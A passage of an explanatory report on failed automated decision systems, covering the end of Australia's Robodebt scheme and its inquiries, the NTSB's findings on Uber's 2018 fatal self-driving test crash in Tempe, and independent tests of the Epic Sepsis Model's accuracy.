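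The trials in May and June 2015 were another chance to reconsider. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell on the results, but an email records that Withnell said it would not go to her. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began raising concerns that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. She took them to her supervisor, then to her directors, and in January 2017 to Campbell, who in the Royal Commission's view failed to engage with them. By then Human Services had expanded the scheme from a limited release of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, without properly evaluating the trials or testing the screens on users.

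### How the Ombudsman came to endorse the rule

By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, and there was a report of a young man's suicide. On 6 January, the acting secretary of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had never obtained any on the way the scheme used it, and its lawyers could produce only weak arguments in favour. According to the Royal Commission, Campbell then told staff to stop work on the request because she feared the Commonwealth Ombudsman would discover that the scheme was unlawful. The anti-corruption investigation examined this allegation too and cleared her of corrupt conduct.

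The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had just opened an inquiry that included the scheme's legality. On 16 January his staff met officials from both departments. Wilson and her colleagues from Social Services did not mention the 2014 advice. Two days later a colleague asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice for a new opinion. The lawyer now wrote that the government could act on averaged income "as a last resort", but she cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice, it received only the new opinion.

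The Ombudsman's staff found out part of this anyway. Human Services had separately given them the brief that Morrison signed, which referred to new legislation, and they asked Social Services about it. On 1 March Social Services handed over the 2014 advice and said that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the original plan already let them do so. The secretary of Social Services, Finn Pratt, then signed a letter saying that the system operated in line with the law. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether there was any advice.

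In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported technical problems but concluded that the scheme's business rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers and officials cited that report for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

Before reporting, the Ombudsman's office already had the 2014 warning, the contrary 2017 opinion and a brief saying that the law would have to change. The Royal Commission found the department's explanation unconvincing on its face. But the office had no independent legal opinion to set against a secretary's written assurance, and it let Human Services contribute heavily to its report. An overseer that relies on a department both to supply documents and to explain them can be misled about both the evidence and its meaning. The office could have published "we could not establish that this is lawful" without any new evidence, and that would have been far more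 useful than endorsing the rule.

Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, could also have acted. He considered himself bound by Cabinet's decision, but the Royal Commission observed that he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister. He did add a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, but staff still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the next three financial years. Having staff apply a wrong rule offered little protection, as with Michigan's examiners.

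### A report nobody collected, and rulings nobody published

Campbell had also hired the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) at the end of January 2017 to report on the scheme's problems. By June its report was nearly finished, and it was critical. Human Services paid the rest of the fee but never took delivery of the report. The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had decided the contents would damage the department and herself. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later demanded PwC's records of any instruction not to complete the report. The firm produced eight documents, none of which contained such an instruction, and the investigation did not find Campbell corrupt. Whoever made the decision, the review was not really independent, because the department could choose not to receive a critical report.

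Meanwhile, people were challenging their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered government decisions. Its members set aside a number of debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned. One ruling, on 8 March 2017, held that averaging was unlawful for this reason. Human Services did not appeal. It corrected the individual debt, as directed, but kept using the rule on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

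### Doubts in 2018 and an answer in 2019

Campbell moved to Social Services in September 2017, and Renée Leon replaced her at Human Services. Leon had no part in designing the scheme, and in early 2018 she asked the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, whether it was lawful. By Leon's account, Musolino replied that decision-makers may rely on the best available evidence. The Royal Commission considered that this did not answer the question, because the best available evidence may still be too poor to prove a debt. It concluded that Musolino was protecting herself, since sound advice in 2018 would have led people to ask why she had not given it in 2017. The anti-corruption investigation did not find her conduct corrupt.

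Kristin Lumley, a middle-ranking official at Social Services, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017, but her superiors had refused her request to seek outside advice. Her doubts grew after she read a journal article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member who had himself ruled against Robodebt debts. In July 2018 a more senior official, Allyson Essex, agreed to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In its draft advice of 14 August, the firm said that the government could not determine a person's entitlement by averaging income from tax data. Lumley followed up on the advice until December, but Social Services, which had paid the bill, never asked for a final version. The Royal Commission suggested that Essex may have hesitated because the advice would be highly awkward for her new secretary, Campbell. Essex's superiors denied having heard of it. If she had sent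 it to the minister, the scheme might have ended more than a year earlier.

Legal challenges by two recipients finally forced officials to address whether the rule was lawful. Madeleine Masterton applied to the Federal Court in February 2019, and within days Human Services recalculated her debt. Government lawyers advised in March that average income could not establish a debt for someone whose earnings varied. The department wiped out the debt, hoping to end the case before the court could rule, and agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, for an opinion.

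That same month, Leon persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a follow-up report. She told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". The government lawyers' advice arrived three weeks later, two days before he sent her the revised report, but she did not correct her statement. Human Services, soon renamed Services Australia, then took five months to brief the Solicitor-General. He advised on 24 September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. His opinion took another five weeks to reach the minister, Stuart Robert, and more than six to reach Social Services. On 19 November, Robert announced that the government would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. The second recipient, Deanna Amato, obtained a court declaration to the same effect that month.

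The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. It puts the total repaid or written off at $1.751 billion, or $2.4 billion including a further settlement in 2025. Cabinet had expected the whole package of measures to save $1.7 billion.

### Two inquiries and six officials

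The Royal Commission named the six people in a sealed chapter. The anti-corruption body decided in April 2024 not to investigate any of them, but its inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. A new team took over the case and heard the six and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days.

| Person and post at the time | Royal Commission | National Anti-Corruption Commission |
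|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Set out to mislead Cabinet in 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services about averaging |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct, for the same reason |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
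| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legality in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knew that Cabinet was being misled; stopped the legal advice and the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

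Holmes examined everything that went wrong with the scheme, while the later investigation covered particular events and had to decide whether each person's conduct met a statutory definition of corruption. Its report agrees with many of her criticisms and says there was "serious maladministration", but that this is often not corruption.

The disagreement over Morrison matters most for anyone designing a sign-off process. In February he had signed a brief saying the law would have to change, but in March he took a proposal to Cabinet saying it would not. Holmes thought he was not entitled to rely on the proposal without asking what had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that this was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio in that budget, and that ministers had to trust the checklists their departments had certified. It accepted his evidence, supported by every official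 who testified on the point, that he never said he wanted to avoid legislation. It also thought an experienced politician who suspected a deception would have expected it to be exposed.

This is a persuasive defence of Morrison's honesty, but it also means that the most senior person to approve Robodebt could not be expected to notice that its legal basis had disappeared within a month. If Cabinet works that way, the real check is whoever fills in the checklist, and for Robodebt that was the departments promoting it.

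No one will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explained that key admissions by Withnell and Wilson are inadmissible in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Both have retired from the public service.

### "Just get it done"

Both reports describe causes of Robodebt beyond any dishonesty by two people. The government elected in 2013 had promised to cut debt, and Morrison said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission found that the proposal responded precisely to what the minister had said he wanted, and that doubts about it went unspoken or unheard because officials felt they must "just get it done". Staff said they feared delivering bad news. Human Services was also reluctant to share details with Social Services, the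 one department likely to object.

The anti-corruption report gives similar reasons for Withnell's conduct. His colleagues in the compliance branch were profoundly ignorant of social security law and did not properly involve the department's lawyers. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary above him, put unreasonable pressure on staff to meet an unrealistic timetable and keep to early cost estimates. In January 2017, when others were discussing outside legal advice, she wrote that they should "not scare the horses".

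These explanations are plausible, but they can be used to excuse too much. Lumley and Taylor worked in the same departments under the same pressures, and both objected in writing. Neither had the authority to stop the scheme, and the people who did had already promised the savings.

### What Australia has changed

The government published its response to the Royal Commission in November 2023, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into Robodebt*. By February 2026 the prime minister's department reported that it had carried out the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and on dealings with the Ombudsman. A Cabinet proposal must now state whether it needs a change in the law, and ministers must receive any legal advice on this with the proposal. The recommendations also called for a law requiring departments to help the Ombudsman, and for a log of their communications with his office.

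Had those rules applied in 2015, Cabinet would have seen the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers the rules sufficient and says they include a requirement to obtain independent legal advice. The text that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published is weaker, because it does not require anyone to seek advice. It covers "any legal advice" that already exists and whether the government's own solicitors have reviewed it. An official who expects unwelcome advice therefore still has a reason not to seek it, much as Human Services went without advice on averaging until 2017.

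Reform of automated decision-making itself has been slower. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework, with plain explanations, a clear route to review and business rules that independent experts can examine. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

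Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, let humans override high-risk decisions and give people a fast review. According to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would also prohibit unlawful automation and generally prevent software from making discretionary judgements. The site lists only the bill's introduction and second reading, both on 7 September. As of late 2026, Australia has no general law on automated decisions by government.

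A narrower duty of transparency under the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026 for both agencies and companies, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the information commissioner looked at 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

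In November 2025 Australia's health department made an assessment tool mandatory for deciding how much support older people receive at home, and human assessors could not override its result. Some people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened were put in a lower category. iTnews reports an Ombudsman's investigation and 834 requests for internal review. Chaney says that the government's eventual fix covers only "clearly incorrect" cases. A bill on disability insurance would go further and let computers make "evaluative determinations", which involve discretion or judgement. Senate committees look for such powers when they examine laws on automated decisions, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026).

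Carney argues that Australia has restored adequate ways for individuals to correct an automated decision, but has neglected structural causes of harm, such as the imbalance of power between a government that automates decisions and the people it scores. He wants more proactive oversight, possibly by new regulators. Robodebt supports his main point. In 2017, people who reached the tribunal could have their debts set aside, but the department kept applying the same rule to everyone else. A new regulator would help only if it could suspend a rule for everyone and search a department's files itself, without relying on the department's account of them.

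## How Uber set safety requirements for its own test cars

Government agencies chose the rules behind MiDAS and Robodebt, but the ride-hailing company Uber set nearly all the safety requirements itself when it tested self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona. The state asked for neither an application nor a safety plan. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe.

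The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account.

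### The last six seconds

The sensors worked, and the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then classified her as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
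| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" typical of its class. A vehicle's goal was to continue along its lane, while an unknown object had no goal. Whenever the classification changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using its earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane as a vehicle would. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, although her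 successive positions would have shown her walking across the road.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and there was no room to go around her. The software then suppressed emergency braking for one second without alerting Vasquez. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez, who had looked up about a second before impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

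### What each design choice traded

The NTSB does not say why Uber discarded an object's history when its classification changed. One possible reason is that the earlier positions might belong to a different object that the software had confused with this one. But the rule meant that the software kept the least information about the objects it had the most trouble identifying.

Uber's treatment of people outside crosswalks is harder to defend. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software did not assign these pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from their movement, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. This design had a benefit, because a car that expects everyone at the kerb to step out would make many needless stops. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely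 met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Like the engineers whose software assumed that a landed plane's wheels are turning, Uber's engineers relied on an assumption that was sometimes false, and other people in the company knew this.

Uber told the NTSB that it used the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres. It defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Needless hard braking is dangerous to people in vehicles behind. Other vehicles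 had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months, though the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to sudden braking.

If the hazard was still there after one second, the car braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, so it braked more gently in the worst cases. The fear of false alarms is a reasonable justification for the delay, but it doesn't justify this rule well, because the software had already spent a second checking.

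The limit on how quickly braking could increase kept the car's movements smooth, but it also meant that the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before it hit Herzberg. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to the low thirties under this limit, and to a little over 20 mph under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times higher.

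Uber had also disabled a second braking system whenever its software was driving. This was the Volvo XC90's standard automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about the system's 43 mph limit for pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before impact. By December 2018, Uber and Volvo had made the two systems work together.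 Uber could have done that work before testing at 45 mph, though it would have delayed the tests somewhat.

All these choices depended on an alert person in the driver's seat. In the autumn of 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The second person had recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that a new tablet made this easy enough for the driver to do alone. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have objected to the driver watching a television show.

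### Who approved the choices

The NTSB attributes all of these decisions to "ATG". Someone may have approved them, but the published findings do not name anyone who did, or anyone who considered them together. An engineer could reasonably suppress braking for a second if the Volvo system was still on, and a manager could reasonably remove the second operator if the car could brake for itself, but the choices were much more dangerous in combination.

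At the time of the crash, ATG employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or manager responsible solely for the risks of road testing. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed those risks. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, ATG had a technical System Safety team but relied on Uber's corporate "norms", which included "We make bold bets", for general guidance.

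Uber banned operators from using phones and pointed a camera at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the rule. It fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

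The NTSB calls this automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system because it seldom fails. Research in aviation and other fields had shown for decades that people monitor reliable machines poorly. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacency had contributed. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". An organisation's safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how it manages danger. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department provided insufficient oversight.

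Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote separately that everything about the crash was predictable except its exact time and place. An inattentive operator and a pedestrian crossing mid-block at night do seem predictable, but the particular sequence of misclassifications seems less so.

### What Arizona and the federal government had asked for

Arizona had allowed self-driving tests by executive order since 2015, provided that someone inside or outside the vehicle could direct it if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber had an operator in every car, so it did not have to submit anything. The state also had no process for checking the statements.

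The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, had published guidance covering 12 areas of safety. NHTSA invited developers to submit self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's findings, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. Federal rules did not require cars to have a system like Volvo's, so turning it off did not violate them.

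### One conviction

Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Meyer, 2019). The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the question of criminal charges to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in another Arizona county. Polk (2019) concluded in March that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation.

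Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). LAist reported that a court could later reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour.

Vasquez broke a clear rule, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But she was the only person charged, even though Uber had made the car's safety depend on her attention and did little to check that she was watching the road.

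### Whether outsiders could have set the requirements

Uber's engineers knew how often their software raised false alarms and what the cars' sensors could detect. Such knowledge is the usual argument for letting engineers set requirements, and the argument was especially strong here because the software was still changing and there was no agreed way to test it. The NTSB acknowledges that a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings would be difficult to write.

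Outsiders can also choose bad measures. California requires developers to report each year how often a human or the software ends automated driving. Critics cited by the NTSB point out that a company can improve this number by keeping the software in control for longer, even when handing over would be safer. A permit also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the right thing. Uber also tested in San Francisco under California's permit system, and its other Volvos ran the same software as the car in Tempe.

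The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before road testing, and that NHTSA evaluate it. It also recommended that Arizona require an application explaining how a company would manage crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review it. Officials would not design the software under either recommendation. A reviewer could have asked what Uber's car would do if someone crossed mid-block while the operator was looking away. Uber's engineers could have answered from their own specification, and the answer would have been alarming. Their expertise was a good reason for them to write the requirements, but it did not justify letting Uber be the only one to approve them.

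Uber changed its test program after the crash, following internal and external reviews and discussions with the NTSB. It created a separate safety department, put two people back in each car and installed a camera that alerted distracted drivers. The updated software retained an object's history, accounted for possible jaywalking and braked even when it could only soften a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the one-second delay. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

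Another developer has since acquired ATG. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to Uber as closed in 2024, but shows no closing date for the ones made to NHTSA and Arizona.

### What developers must do in 2026

Driverless cars in the United States must meet the ordinary federal vehicle standards or get an exemption, and developers must report certain crashes to NHTSA. No federal standard yet covers how the driving software performs. In July 2026 the government was developing requirements for how these cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million project with an industry standards group to gather data for the first performance standards. In Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026), NHTSA head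 Jonathan Morrison said the agency would rely on "strong enforcement oversight while we create performance requirements".

Meanwhile, NHTSA has allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years without meeting parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that the agency can attach operating conditions and change them as the technology develops. This gives it more control over Zoox than any government had over Uber in 2018. A letter NHTSA sent to developers that month, quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), also shows why oversight is needed. It described driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances.

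In May 2026, a House committee voted 62–2 for a bill that would require a "safety case" for automated trucks, which is a documented argument that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that the transport department would have two years to write the standard. The safety case would have to include a hazard analysis and show that the truck can detect pedestrians and cyclists. But FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* notes that manufacturers would certify their own compliance, as they already do for other vehicle standards.

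State requirements still vary widely. Zoox needs state approval before launching its service, and California requires several permits, but the NTSB says many states have no specific risk-management requirements for testing. Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, asked Congress in July to require the whole industry to have safety management systems, which the NTSB had recommended to Uber. He also asked for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. If Congress granted the override before NHTSA finished its performance standards, developers in the programme could again be setting most of their own requirements.

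## How hospitals came to rely on a vendor's accuracy figures for sepsis prediction

The hundreds of American hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model had less control over it than Uber had over the software it wrote and tested on public roads, because Epic had built the model and measured its accuracy on other hospitals' patients. When University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's patients in 2021, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that most of its alerts were false.

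Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in deaths. But the early signs are vague, and doctors often can't be sure until afterwards that a patient had sepsis.

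The Epic Sepsis Model uses a simple kind of machine learning called penalised logistic regression. It combines a patient's demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold, which Epic recommended setting between 5 and 8. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that an operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

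### A free model in the records system

Epic Systems supplied electronic records software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems in 2021, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software included a sepsis prediction model, which 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using by then.

Epic says it does not charge for the model. In 2017 it also launched the Honor Roll, a programme that rewarded hospitals for adopting certain features. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another vendor's sepsis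 model or one of their own. That is a fair correction, but for a hospital already using Epic's records, the free model was surely the easiest way to qualify. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on sepsis, which gave managers another reason to be seen acting on it.

A hospital that turns on a free feature skips the usual steps of a purchase, such as comparing bids or withholding payment until a product passes a test. Without those steps, nobody has an obvious occasion to demand evidence that the feature works.

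Epic's documentation reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, based on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hospitals cannot work out from the AUC alone how many alerts will be false, because that depends on the alert threshold and on how common sepsis is among their patients. They also cannot use it to determine whether alerts will arrive before a doctor has noticed the problem.

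Independent testing came late. UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, licensed the model in 2017 and took part in an early study of it, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), but that study had at least one author from Epic. The Michigan researchers described their test, published in June 2021, as the first independent one.

### What the model did at Michigan Medicine

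Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of these hospitalisations. The model's AUC for predicting sepsis was 0.63.

At the hospital's threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. These rates correspond roughly to the following counts per 1,000 hospitalisations.

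| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would miss two thirds of the patients who had it. The benefit is smaller than the 22 correct alerts suggest, because clinicians gave most of those patients timely antibiotics anyway. In the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, which is about five per 1,000 hospitalisations, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

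Epic disputed the study. It said in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It added that their low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while ordinary doctors and nurses should use a higher one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic also cited the 183 patients in its own defence, arguing that staff might otherwise have missed them.

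The argument about the threshold is weak. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases than the two thirds already missed. Changing the threshold also has no effect on the AUC. Epic's point about the 183 patients is better. If each check takes a nurse a few minutes, it may be reasonable to do 38 checks to reach one patient sooner. But staff have limited attention, and if they find that seven out of eight alerts are false, they may stop looking carefully. Someone at each hospital needed to decide how many false alarms were acceptable, and an AUC would not have helped with that decision.

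Epic also denied that the model was secret, since customers' administrators could see its formula, its inputs and the company's accuracy measurements. Those customers could therefore have tested the model themselves, as Michigan eventually did.

### Two definitions of sepsis

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from what each side counted as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, told the University of Michigan that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Billing practices differ between hospitals and even departments. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but a warning would be most useful in the cases they miss.

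The researchers instead counted patients who met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also counted patients with a relevant diagnosis code if two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure appeared within six hours of each other. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical use to hospitals or patients.

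An independent test supports this explanation. Dutta and colleagues note that Cull and colleagues evaluated the same model in 2023 using diagnosis codes and got an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure was therefore reproducible, but it did not measure what a hospital would want to know. Like the car-loan company that predicted what its data allowed, Epic had chosen a target that was easy to find in the records.

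### Accuracy at nine other hospitals

Michigan Medicine might have been an unusually hard place to test the model. In 2023, researchers from Michigan and two other universities reported on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients.

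Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained each hospital's results from the researchers. The AUCs at the nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The model tended to perform worse where sepsis was more common and a warning system was needed more. The two lowest AUCs, 0.54 and 0.56, came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest came from hospitals where fewer than 5% did.

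Patel and colleagues combined these results with two studies from Michigan and estimated an overall AUC of 0.65. The estimate is a little rough because the Michigan studies share some patients and Cull's more favourable result is left out. Patel and colleagues also found that Epic's figures are not always too high. For its deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, independent tests gave an AUC of 0.79 against the company's 0.80. A hospital could not have guessed which of Epic's figures would be accurate for its own patients.

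### Predicting what doctors already suspected

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. Both orders go into the patient's record, and the Epic model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. The model's score may then rise and trigger an alert for sepsis that the doctor already suspects.

Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy came from this effect, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020. They calculated the model's accuracy three times at a threshold of 6, excluding more of the later scores each time. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis.

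| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The accuracy in the first row is higher than any figure Epic advertised, but it counts scores from after the patient developed sepsis. In the last row, the model does no better than chance. About 5% of all the patients developed sepsis, and an alert at that stage gave staff almost no information about which ones would. This matters for most sepsis cases, because in 85% of them clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the definition.

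Some of the drop occurs because prediction is harder early in a hospital stay, when the record contains less. To check this, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than that of Epic's model. The last row is also a strict test, since a doctor may order a lactate measurement without strongly suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only antibiotics and fluids as signs of treatment, the AUC was 0.55, which is still poor for a warning system.

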